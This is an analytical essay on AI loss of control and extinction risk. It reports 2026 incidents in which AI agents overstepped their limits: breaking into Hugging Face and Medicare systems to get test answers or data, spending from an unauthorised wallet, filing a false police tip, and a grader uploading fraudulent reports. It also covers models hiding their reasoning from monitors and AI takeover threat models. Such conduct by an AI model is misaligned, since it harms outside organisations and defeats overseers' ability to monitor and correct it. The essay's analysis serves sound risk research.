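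Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that people who write about losing control rarely explain what control is. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Whoever is in control must be able to choose and revise goals, see and respond to what is happening, have enough capacity to cope with disruption, and keep everyone who helps working towards compatible ends. On this definition, people can lose control without any machine gaining it. If faulty ordering software kept food from reaching a city's shops, for example, residents would have lost control of their food supply. Control also comes in degrees. A firm might lose control of its payroll while its country's government remained in charge.

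This critique is right that many accounts assume an AI system escaping its limits leads to humanity losing its future, without explaining how. But Chin and colleagues define loss of control very broadly. They accept that, by their definition, the potential for it has existed for a long time, and most past losses were presumably ordinary and reversible. To tell bounded from existential risk, we still have to ask whether people can regain control.

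### The incidents of 2026

During 2026, AI agents repeatedly exceeded their limits on real computer systems. The most serious known case is the July intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills and meant to keep them off the internet, but they got online and attacked other companies, largely to look for answers to the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model it never intended to release was mainly responsible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for one of its security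 monitoring tools.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company closed the route the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the exposed credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with the public models on its site. OpenAI quarantined the research model, paused part of its training programme and tightened its test environments.

OpenAI had missed several chances to prevent this. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, but the staff on call let the test continue. After the agents caused an outage on July 4, the company rebuilt the affected service, which wiped the message board. The people in charge of the repair didn't know the board existed, and the agents made a new one on July 8, the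 day the rebuilt service was ready.

The Australian case did less damage but took much longer to come to light. On June 19 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, deleted anything or kept its access. The company reported the breach by emailing a public tip inbox, where the message sat unread for almost 36 hours. The agency then confirmed the weakness within a few days and strengthened the portal, but the prime minister's office did not hear about the breach until nine days after the email. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reports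 that three other government systems may also have been compromised.

By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes the latest cases. One agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website after the site refused it access. Another found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and spent money from it, after reasoning that the wallet was public and its "funds could be stolen anytime". In response to these and other cases, OpenAI blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring to all such runs.

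Anthropic disclosed similar cases in October. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around website restrictions, both in tests and in internal use. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) adds that the disclosure prompted a White House directive telling AI firms to secure their systems. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) describes a July case in which Claude sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal and cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

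The table shows how long four of these incidents took to surface.

| Incident | Date in 2026 | Days until the AI company noticed | Days until the victim or the public heard from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face servers | July 11 | 8 | 10 |
| Medicare portal | June 19 | at most 54 | 83 |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | June 26 | 67 to 96 | about 110 |
| False police tip | July | at most about 60 | about 60 |

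Hugging Face found the intrusion itself, without having to wait for OpenAI, and announced it by July 16, five days after the agents first ran code on its servers.

### What stopped the damage

All of these harms were bounded. The known damage consists of copied data, exposed credentials, a little stolen money and a lot of work for security teams, far below the threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in California's law. Anthropic admitted over the summer that its models had also broken into three outside organisations, but it reported that the models kept to the goal of solving the exercises they had been set, worked alone and did not try to hide what they had done. In some cases they tried to stop the task.

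OpenAI also seems to have learned from its mistakes. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The most recent of the 19 cases happened on October 6 and was public ten days later. A list of this kind always makes recent detection look fast, so the drop from 83 days to ten may not be a real improvement. If an agent misbehaved in October and OpenAI didn't find out until December, the case could not have been on the October list.

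In several cases, though, nobody stopped the agent. The one in the Medicare portal took what it was looking for and left, and OpenAI found the evidence weeks later in a review that covered billions of runs. The damage was limited because the agent's task was small, and human defences had little to do with it. An agent trying to establish itself could have used those 54 days to spread. If the number of computers it controlled had doubled every month, it would have ended with about 3.5 times as many, and if the number had doubled every week, about 210 times as many.

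The published cases also include only incidents that somebody detected. Agents that cover their tracks are harder to find, so detection times for agents that didn't may be a poor guide to how long a careful one could go undetected. Some incidents became public only because outsiders went looking. In September, independent researchers reported about 17,000 posts by AI agents on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI confirmed its role the next day. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, Reuters reported that the company's leaders had known for weeks.

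Other dangerous industries don't leave such reports to a company's discretion or a public inbox. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine cases of incident reporting in safety-critical industries to see who has to report, to whom, and what happens afterwards. A better system for AI would have saved weeks in the Medicare case, but only after OpenAI had noticed the breach, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't seen.

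The incidents are therefore good evidence that people can repair damage done by agents that don't resist, but much weaker evidence about agents that do. Nate Soares, who called the Hugging Face intrusion "GPT's first felony", sees it as a step towards agents that seize energy, computing power or human helpers. "We're not there yet, but that's the trajectory we're on," he told the New York Times (republished in Malaysia's The Star as *When AI goes rogue*, 2026). Whether he is right depends on what could make a repairable failure like this permanent.

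### One flaw in many copies

A thousand copies of one AI model all have the same weaknesses, unlike a thousand human employees. Suppose each worker, human or AI, has a 1% chance of making a certain serious error on any day. Both workforces will average ten errors a day. If the errors are independent, more than 25 will occur in a day less than once a century. But if the copies all react to the same trigger, they may make no errors for 99 days and then 1,000 on the next. An organisation that has absorbed ten errors a day for years may still not know how to survive a thousand at once.

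Developers answer that they can release a model in stages, first to a few users with limited permissions and then more widely. This catches common faults while the damage is still small. It is less useful for faults that appear only under rare conditions or when many copies interact. Warnings don't always prevent harm either. According to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), users around the world reported in July that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files and databases, although OpenAI had warned of such risks. Those failures were easy to notice because the data was missing.

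Identical copies don't always behave the same way, however. During the Hugging Face intrusion, the agents shared discoveries and divided up the work, and one that had hesitated carried on after another posted a go-ahead. But some agents read the same messages, wrote that the activity was unethical and took no part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Since instructions and circumstances differ from copy to copy, a shared flaw won't necessarily show up in all of them. But the agents that refused didn't prevent the intrusion.

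Layered defences offer better protection, provided the layers fail for different reasons. If each of three independent checks misses one dangerous action in ten, only one in a thousand gets past all three. If the checks tend to miss the same actions, as many as one in ten could get through. OpenAI had several useful layers in July but had not applied them to these tests. When it later ran the same kind of test with the instructions and software that ChatGPT's customers get, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. The company also found that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

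Some layers are AI models that check other AI models, and they may share the faults of the models they check. In the hospital data case, an automated grader did not consistently mark the agent's conduct as a problem. In the October 6 case, a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its own findings. Human reviewers would fail in different ways, but they can't read billions of transcripts. Anthropic combines automated and human checks. It says it has built a classifier that blocks an agent's attempt to break out of a test, ends the task and alerts a person.

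### Good behaviour as a strategy

Bostrom described a more troubling possibility, the "treacherous turn", in *Superintelligence*. A weak system with bad aims would have a reason to cooperate, since its developers would change or delete it if it rebelled. Once it was strong enough to win, it would no longer have that reason, and the developers could not have predicted the change from its earlier good behavior.

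The usual reply is that no AI system will deceive perfectly from the start. A system that gave itself away in 1% of tests would have a 95% chance of being caught at least once in 300. Earlier models' attempts should also be clumsier and serve as a warning, because the ability to deceive people has to develop like any other. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) propose watching for such signs as intelligence agencies watch for signs of an attack. They list seven indicators, including scheming, self-preservation and unauthorised acquisition of resources, and set out a scale of alarm from 0 to 5. At level 1 the behaviour has appeared only in research or controlled tests, at level 3 it recurs across different real uses, and at level 5 corrective measures no longer work. They expect loss of control to emerge gradually, which would give people time to react.

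The Hugging Face intrusion doesn't fit this scale well. It happened in a controlled test, which suggests level 1, but it did measurable harm to another company, which belongs at level 4. If tests aren't properly contained, a scale that treats them as safer than real use will lead to warnings that come too late.

The incident also shows that a warning is useful only if somebody recognises it. The agents left plenty of evidence, including written doubts about whether their actions were allowed, and people at OpenAI saw some of the activity seven weeks before the company understood it. This weakens the optimistic reply but doesn't refute it, because OpenAI's later monitoring easily detected the same behaviour when the company ran it on the old records.

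That monitoring relies largely on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Mills (2026), in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning entirely or write a misleading version for the people watching. Mills cites anonymous sources and gives no figures for how often this happens. If it became common, monitors could miss failures they would once have caught.

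### When switching off costs too much

People may hesitate to turn off a system even when they know it is dangerous. A hospital or power company that has run on AI for years may no longer have staff who can do the work without it. Gruetzemacher counts this as accidental loss of control, because it can happen even if no system is trying to undermine anyone. In the worst cases he considers, stopping a hostile system could mean cutting off electricity on a scale that endangers people on life support. A government would have to be very sure of the threat to order this, and a clever system would try to hide the evidence.

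For accidents, Gruetzemacher suggests automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt trading when share prices collapse, or the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. These breakers act before anyone has to make a painful decision, and people can reset them quickly. They suit failures that end when the machines stop interacting. A hostile system would adapt, so responding to one requires a planned series of increasingly strong measures, which someone with the proper authority must approve.

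His other proposal is to make a shutdown less painful by preparing spare generating capacity, stocks of food and secure supplies of medicine. If leaders know the country can manage for a few weeks, they are more likely to act early, and an AI system considering a takeover would have less reason to expect success. The measures would also help in a storm or a war, so a government could justify them without settling the argument about AI. But they cost money every year, and the amount of work that depends on AI may be growing faster than the stocks, which can't replace the people who used to do that work and have since retired.

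### Rivals who carry on

A company that finds a dangerous flaw can stop, but its competitors may not. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, said the company understands what is at stake and races on because it fears that others will be less responsible. If every company reasons this way, all of them may continue even though each would prefer that they all stop. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that the company is trying its best but has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

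The response to the Hugging Face incident gives some support to both sides. OpenAI paused training on its newest models and delayed the release of Astra at considerable cost, which a company that cared only about winning would not have done. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* reports that in September the company said it did not believe the industry had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". But by October 16, less than two months after reports of the delay, Astra was its flagship product. The incident slowed one leading company for a while, but it didn't lead to an agreement that binds the others.

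If some developers won't stop, everyone else needs to be able to withstand their systems, and defenders can use AI too. Hugging Face's own language models helped detect the intrusion in its ordinary security data. Its analysis agents then worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. This is the best real example so far of AI defending against AI, and the defense succeeded without help from the company whose agents were attacking.

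It also revealed that safety rules in the commercial models Hugging Face first tried blocked analysis of the attack, because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers. Few hospitals or town councils could have done the same. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), defenders will need time to find and build the right tools, while criminals and hostile states develop theirs. A defence that works for a specialist AI company may therefore leave many other organisations exposed, and a system looking for computers to run on could use theirs instead.

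### Models that stay inside the company

Companies could try to avoid these dangers by never releasing their most capable models. Mills spoke to more than two dozen sources and reports that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want to stop training new models altogether. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. "Many" doesn't specify what share of employees hold this view, and worried people may be more willing to talk to a journalist, but neither company dismissed the concern. Anthropic replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

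Anthropic's answer is right, because internal use is also deployment. A model used inside a company can make mistakes, deceive its operators or misuse its access just as it could when working for a customer. Most of OpenAI's published cases come from training or evaluation, which is not quite the same as use, but the distinction matters little to an outsider whose servers the model has entered. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion was for internal use only and ran with fewer safeguards than models released to the public.

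Internal use keeps a dangerous model away from criminals, and the company can record everything the model does and stop every copy at once. But the model may have access that few customers' copies get, and fewer people are in a position to notice when something is wrong. Customers complained about GPT-5.6 as soon as it deleted their files. The Australian government had never heard of the agent that affected it, so it could not have complained.

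Some of Mills's sources favour an arrangement in which companies sell the results of a secret model's work in science or business without giving anyone direct access to the model. Competitors and governments would then know less about what the model could do and have less chance to prepare before another developer built something similar and handled it less carefully.

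## Whether a catastrophe would end in human extinction

An AI system that nobody could stop would not necessarily kill everyone. According to *Extinction of the human species*, some disasters in Earth's distant past might have wiped out humanity if they had happened today, so extinction is possible in principle. But humans are numerous, widespread and adaptable. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why people would fail to stop the disaster and why nobody would survive it or adapt to it. Evidence that AI could start a disaster doesn't answer either question.

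### RAND's three cases

In May 2025 RAND, a US research institute, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team asked only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They did not count the collapse of civilization as extinction if anyone survived.

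The team concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Nine countries have a little over 12,000 warheads, or about one for every 700,000 people. Even if an AI system launched all of them, the explosions could not reach everyone and the fallout could not cover all the world's farmland. The fires would also produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs.

Pandemics worried the team more. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. Even so, the team judged engineered pathogens a plausible extinction threat. The main obstacle to extinction would be communities that isolated themselves once they understood the danger, because an AI system would have to reach them or kill them another way.

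Ordinary global warming would not cause human extinction, since people could move towards the poles. But industry can make gases that trap heat far more strongly than carbon dioxide, and enough of them would leave nowhere habitable. To cause extinction this way, an AI system would have to arrange production on a huge scale without international monitors noticing, which would be difficult because the gases can be detected in the air. In 2018, scientists discovered from air measurements that somebody was secretly making a banned ozone-destroying gas.

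Vermeer says none of these extinctions could happen by accident, and that an AI system would need to meet four conditions to cause one:

- it would have to make extinction its objective
- it would have to control the physical systems that create the threat
- it would have to persuade people to help it, and to hide what it was doing, for long enough to succeed
- it would have to keep going without human support after society began to collapse

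He thinks a system that lacked any of the four would fail. He also finds it plausible that someone could build a system with all of them, perhaps unintentionally.

RAND's hypothesis is hard to refute because it includes the word "conclusively", and a scenario can be worryingly probable without being conclusive. The findings are less reassuring than the hypothesis, since the team could not rule out extinction in two of its three cases. They do show a wide gap between killing nearly everyone and killing everyone. A disaster would have to kill more than 99.9999% of humanity to leave fewer than 5,000 people.

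Survivors' chances also depend on who they are. If survival were random, a death rate of 99.99% would leave five people in a town of 50,000 and about 900 in London, many of them unable to grow food or find one another. If the survivors were mostly islanders and others in remote places, they would still have their families, tools and neighbours, and their chances would be much better. But an intelligent enemy, unlike a natural disaster, might then pursue them. A second disaster with the same death rate would leave about 83 people in the world. The fourth condition matters so much because an AI system that broke down along with the power grid could not go looking for survivors.

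### Control without killing

The nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that people who seize power seldom kill everyone they want to rule. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in May 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or roughly one in 8,000 of the country's population. At the same rate, the whole world would surrender after about a million deaths, fewer than Covid-19 caused.

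The Dutch example is better evidence that a country can be controlled with few deaths than that it can be controlled permanently. The count leaves out the soldiers killed in the days of fighting before the surrender, though including them would not change the point much. More importantly, the occupation lasted only five years, because Germany had not defeated all its enemies. An AI system would have to subdue every country, including several with nuclear weapons, to be sure that no one would come to the rescue. It might also gain control with less violence than the Germans used. The Observatory suggests that it could manipulate people through the media, or steal money and hire them.

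A reader of the reply objected that RAND had deliberately limited its study to ways of killing everyone, and that losing control of AI would not make nuclear weapons any deadlier. The response was that a ruler needs no special weapon and, if its control is permanent, has no reason to hurry. This is persuasive, because an AI system that already governed the world would have met most of RAND's four conditions, leaving only the objective in doubt. It would control the physical systems, have much less need to hide, and have as much time as it wanted to build machines that could run without people.

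RAND's analysis is therefore good evidence against a sudden extinction caused by an AI system that starts from a weak position. It is much weaker evidence that humanity would survive a permanent loss of control, because a large population and remote islands would then offer little protection.

### Marcus on the missing step

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, wrote that people who build AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post had over 150 million views within two days, according to Forlini (2026). Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a longtime critic of the AI industry, responded to Coxon's television appearances in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026).

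Marcus does not believe that machines are trying to take over or that they are superintelligent yet, though he presumes they will eventually become superintelligent. His main argument is that even if machines were superintelligent, were trying to take over and could not be unplugged, someone would still have to explain how this would lead to the death of every human being. He has never seen a sophisticated attempt to do so, and he finds this part of Yudkowsky and Soares's book weak. He also complains that people who imagine a war between humans and machines know nothing about how wars work and underestimate humanity.

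Marcus still expects AI to cause deaths and thinks that letting companies regulate themselves is not enough (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*). In 2023 he described a scenario in which someone uses AI to cause chaos in the markets, a country blames the wrong government, and the dispute escalates to nuclear war. He called such scenarios serious but said of extinction, "I don't know" (Briefly, *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*).

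The computer scientist Toby Walsh makes a similar point about power in Information Age's *How would AI actually kill all humans?* (2026). A superintelligence would need planning permission to cover the planet with paperclip factories, and it would face lawsuits, protesters and a public that already objects to data centres. These obstacles could slow a takeover considerably, but they would not protect anyone afterwards, because the AI system would then control the planning offices and the courts.

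The best answer to Marcus is that extinction need not involve a war. Most species that humans have wiped out died because people hunted them for profit, cleared their land or brought in other animals, and hardly anyone wanted them gone. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise expect extinction as a side effect of a superintelligence pursuing its goals, according to the summary in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*. AI systems that had already taken control might keep building factories and power stations until the planet was too hot, or too short of land and water, for anyone to survive, so they would not need to hunt down the last people.

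This answer supplies the step that Marcus says is missing, but it assumes that AI systems have already taken control, which needs its own explanation. It also weakens the case for extinction by 2030. An AI system that killed its engineers, miners and power workers before machines could replace them would soon stop running. Until machines can replace them, the same instrumental reasoning that might lead the system to resist shutdown gives it a reason to keep people alive. Replacing them would take a vast number of robots and factories, and heavy industry changes slowly. Marcus has good reason to doubt the date, but his case is weaker if he means that no such extinction could ever happen.

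### What would kill people after a takeover

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Ryan Greenblatt, estimates how many people would die if misaligned AI systems seized effectively all power. In that case, Greenblatt puts the chance of literal extinction within 300 years at about 25%, and expects that on average about half of the people alive at the time of the takeover would die. He describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative, so his reasons are more useful than his numbers.

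Industrial expansion is the largest cause of extinction in Greenblatt's estimate, at about 15%. He thinks the expansion would kill everyone if the AI systems didn't care about people at all. But sparing people would probably delay it by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the systems could eventually reach, so even a faint preference for keeping humans alive could be enough. Greenblatt thinks there is an 85% chance of such a preference, which might come from training or from a deal with another powerful party that wanted humans to survive (he includes alien civilizations). He also sees a 20% chance that a faint preference would fail, for example because the systems were impatient or were competing too fiercely with one another. Together, these estimates imply about a 68% chance that a faint preference exists and is enough, before he adds the chance that the systems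 care about humans a good deal more.

One commenter on the notes would put the chance that an AI system that had taken over would care even slightly about people at no more than 10–15%. The commenter argues that if developers knew how to make a system care about people for their own sake, there would probably have been no takeover. This is a good reason to doubt that a hostile system would have the concern its developers intended. It is a weaker reason to doubt partial or accidental concern, which a system might pick up from the human writing it learned from, along with aims that led it to take over. If the chance of slight concern were 12% instead of 85%, a faint preference would save people in only about one case in ten. Much of the disagreement about extinction therefore depends on a guess about whether such a system would care about people slightly or not at all.

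The takeover itself could also kill people. Greenblatt expects more deaths if the AI systems are relatively weak, because they would be less sure of winning or keeping power while most people were alive. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that survivors might build a rival superintelligence, and that killing them would be easier than watching them all: "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" But building a superintelligence requires advanced chips and a great deal of electricity, so an AI system could remove the threat by taking over the chip factories and power stations. A few hundred thousand farmers would pose no threat. The argument therefore explains why a takeover might kill billions of people better than why it would kill the last million. A commenter in the same discussion thinks the chance that a takeover would kill billions is closer to 50% than to 99%.

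The remaining cause Greenblatt considers is an AI system whose goals include killing people, or changing them so much that they might as well be dead. He thinks this is unlikely and gives it a 4% chance of causing extinction.

Greenblatt's figures can be used to check whether other claims are consistent. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic said in September that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. If only a quarter of takeovers led to extinction, and AI could not cause extinction any other way, he would have to put the chance of a takeover in that decade above 40%. Hubinger may well think a takeover is more likely to lead to extinction than Greenblatt does. But good evidence for a 10% chance of takeover is not enough to support a 10% chance of extinction.

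### When people do the killing

AI could also help people who want to kill on a large scale. Sienicki and Sienicki note that such misuse can begin with a system that has little autonomy and works as its makers intended, so it could happen well before any system could take over. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* ranks war as the biggest threat because of its severity and its clear routes to large-scale damage. Among weapons, the overview lists AI-enhanced cyberattacks and biological weapons as the main near-term dangers.

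The table applies RAND's four conditions to both kinds of killer.

| Condition | Misaligned AI acting alone | People using obedient AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting everyone dead | Unlikely as an aim in itself, though deaths could be a side effect of other aims | Very rare, but a few cults and individuals have wanted it |
| Controlling the means | It would have to acquire them | Some governments already have nuclear weapons, but most groups have nothing comparable |
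| Getting help in secret | It would have to deceive, persuade or pay people | Any follower or official could refuse or inform the police |
| Carrying on after a collapse | Possible once machines can maintain themselves | The attackers would probably be dead or struggling to survive |

People can meet the second condition more easily, and some already have motives for mass killing short of extinction. States that go to war usually want to win and to have something left to govern. Terrorists usually want followers, territory or revenge on a particular enemy. These aims could still lead to hundreds of millions of deaths if a war escalated or a disease spread further than its makers expected, and misuse seems the more likely cause of a disaster on that scale in the next few years. It is a less likely cause of extinction, because few attackers would want to kill everyone and fewer still would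 be able to.

The two causes can also combine. Someone who wanted everyone dead could give that aim to an AI system capable of carrying on alone. This would supply the motive that a misaligned system might lack. The Observatory argues that the danger exists once AI is capable enough to take control, whether the cause is misalignment or bad actors.

Many defences work against both. Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and improving pandemic surveillance. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report on a series of crisis exercises, lists similar measures for governments, including better biological early warning and monitoring of the spread of dangerous capabilities. These measures would help against a terrorist group or an AI system that had escaped from a laboratory, but much less against an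 AI system that had already taken over the agencies responsible for them.

Prevention carries its own danger. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that any way of stopping people or machines from killing everyone requires somebody to have the power to stop them, whether centralized or spread widely. If AI gave thousands of people the means to commit mass killing, governments might want to watch everybody all the time. A state that could do this would be very hard to remove if it later turned bad.

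### Surviving without control

If a quarter of takeovers end in extinction, the other three quarters leave at least some people alive. The usual definition can count those outcomes as existential too, but there are reasons to hesitate before using the word. When Coxon warns that AI could kill us all, his listeners think of their own deaths. They might reasonably feel misled if the evidence concerned a future in which they lived to old age under AI rule. Very few people today have real influence over humanity's future, and some people without it also lead happy lives. If AI systems kept everyone healthy and prosperous, many people might not miss the power they had lost.

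They would have lost the collective ability to put things right. People have escaped from many bad governments because a ruler died, soldiers refused to fire, workers went on strike or a foreign army arrived. AI rulers would not grow old, and with machines as soldiers and workers they would not need human obedience. A rival AI system might overthrow them, but it would have no obvious reason to hand power back to humans. So a permanent tyranny is easier to imagine with AI than without it. But Sienicki and Sienicki do not count handing decisions to AI as permanent disempowerment while people still have a realistic way to take them back.

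People who survived might still live in poor conditions. Greenblatt points out that an AI system with only a faint preference for human survival might boil the oceans but keep people alive in a shelter. It would be strange to call that a bounded harm just because some people survived. Their survival would also depend on the AI system keeping that preference, and even a small yearly chance of losing it would add up over centuries. One expert quoted in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* expects that humanity could be completely disempowered and go extinct, either quickly or gradually.

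Even if the word covered only extinction, using it would still involve a value judgement. Elon Musk wrote in October 2026 that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took him to mean that machines should replace humanity. Someone who held that view might not consider even extinction a catastrophe, though most people would.

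Disempowerment deserves to be called existential if it is permanent and leaves people with little say in how they live. It still helps to specify whether an estimate covers extinction or disempowerment, because their probabilities can differ greatly. Carlsmith's credences imply a 5.4% chance that misaligned AI permanently disempowers humanity by 2070. With Greenblatt's estimate, that divides into about 1.4% for extinction and 4% for survival without control, so excluding extinction would remove only about a quarter of the risk. If 90% of takeovers led to extinction, the total would still be 5.4%, but excluding extinction would remove nearly all of it.

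The difficulty of killing everyone may make the first outcome less likely and the second more likely, but it does little to reduce their combined probability. To reduce that, a critic would have to show that AI systems are unlikely to take power, or that people could eventually regain it.

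## How gradual economic and political change could become irreversible

Humanity could lose the ability to steer its future even if no AI system tried to take power. In the arguments that follow, AI mostly does what its owners want. The danger is that companies and governments stop needing ordinary people, or a few people use obedient AI to rule everyone else, and nobody can reverse the change.

### Small harms and a final shock

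Most writing on existential risk is about one decisive event, such as a superintelligence seizing control. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts this with accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken society over the years until a shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Climate change is similar, since no single greenhouse gas emission matters much but the total does.

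Her causal model represents the world as a network of connected systems, including the economy, politics and the military. In the decisive case, the disturbance starts with one superintelligence that can reach nearly all of them. Each gain in computing power or resources makes its next gain easier, and nothing counteracts this growth. In the accumulative case, the disturbances start with many ordinary AI systems, each affecting only the parts of society connected to it. The effects then reinforce one another. For example, if a government uses AI to watch its citizens, they may resist, and the government may respond by watching them more closely. As the damage builds up, society becomes less able to correct itself.

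Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth, and faked media have made sensible public debate almost impossible. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, people don't trust anyone who tries to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

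Some made-up figures show how much the earlier weakening could matter. If only a once-in-1,000-years shock could bring down a healthy society, that society has about a 3% chance of collapsing in the next 30 years. If a once-in-50-years shock is enough to bring down a weakened society, the chance is about 45%, even though the shocks are no worse.

One objection is that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, as Covid-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. Interconnection explains how a collapse could spread, but not why it would last. The world economy recovered from Covid-19, and after the blackout in her scenario, the survivors would still have engineers, libraries and most of their power stations. The scenario is a plausible account of an enormous but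 bounded disaster, and it would be existential only if something kept people from rebuilding.

### Why institutions serve people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how gradual change might become irreversible without any crash. They observe that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well at present, but that nothing guarantees they always will. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems can't run without human work and thought. If AI takes over that work, both kinds of influence weaken.

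Firms pay wages because they need workers, and they make things people want because people have wages to spend. If AI does most jobs better and more cheaply, wages shrink as a share of income, and firms do better by selling to whoever has the money, perhaps other firms or the state. Data centre operators could then outbid farmers for land and electricity. Kulveit and colleagues call the early stage relative disempowerment, when people may be getting richer while their share of economic power falls. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure what they need to live.

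Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, so officials and soldiers can limit what a government does by refusing orders. Replacing them with AI would remove this limit, even if nobody intended that.

Culture depends on people too, because they create and pass on its stories, customs and beliefs. Ideas that ruin the lives of people who believe them usually have trouble spreading for long. If AI systems write most of what people read and act as companions to many of them, ideas could spread because they hold attention or suit the systems' owners, even if they harm the people who believe them.

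*Who's in Charge* (2026) looks for an early form of this in everyday chatbot use. It examines conversations in which relying on a chatbot may distort a person's view of reality, produce value judgements that aren't their own, or lead them to act against their values. It distinguishes these effects from the more permanent and structural loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Someone who gets bad advice from a chatbot can stop using it and ask a friend, but doing so won't help a person whose work no employer needs.

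The losses also reinforce one another. A company that grows rich from AI can lobby for weaker regulation, which makes it richer, and pay for media that persuade voters to accept the result. People have usually used one system to defend themselves in another, as when voters support laws that regulate employers or newspapers expose government wrongdoing. Kulveit and colleagues fear that all these defences will weaken at the same time.

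People could lose power gradually without anyone intending it. A manager might replace a team with an AI system because it costs less, and a minister might approve the same change in a benefits office because it shortens queues. Firms or countries that refuse may fall behind. AI may also follow existing harmful incentives more effectively than people did. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) raises this concern about the pursuit of endless economic growth.

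### A state that no longer lives on wages

In a hypothetical country with a national income of $1,000 billion, the government taxes wages at 30% and income from capital at 20%. AI then doubles the national income while the tax rates stay the same. Wages fall to a tenth of the new total, and the rest goes to the owners of AI and other capital.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | $600 billion | $200 billion |
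| Income from capital | $400 billion | $1,800 billion |
| Tax on wages | $180 billion | $60 billion |
| Tax on capital | $80 billion | $360 billion |
| Total tax revenue | $260 billion | $420 billion |
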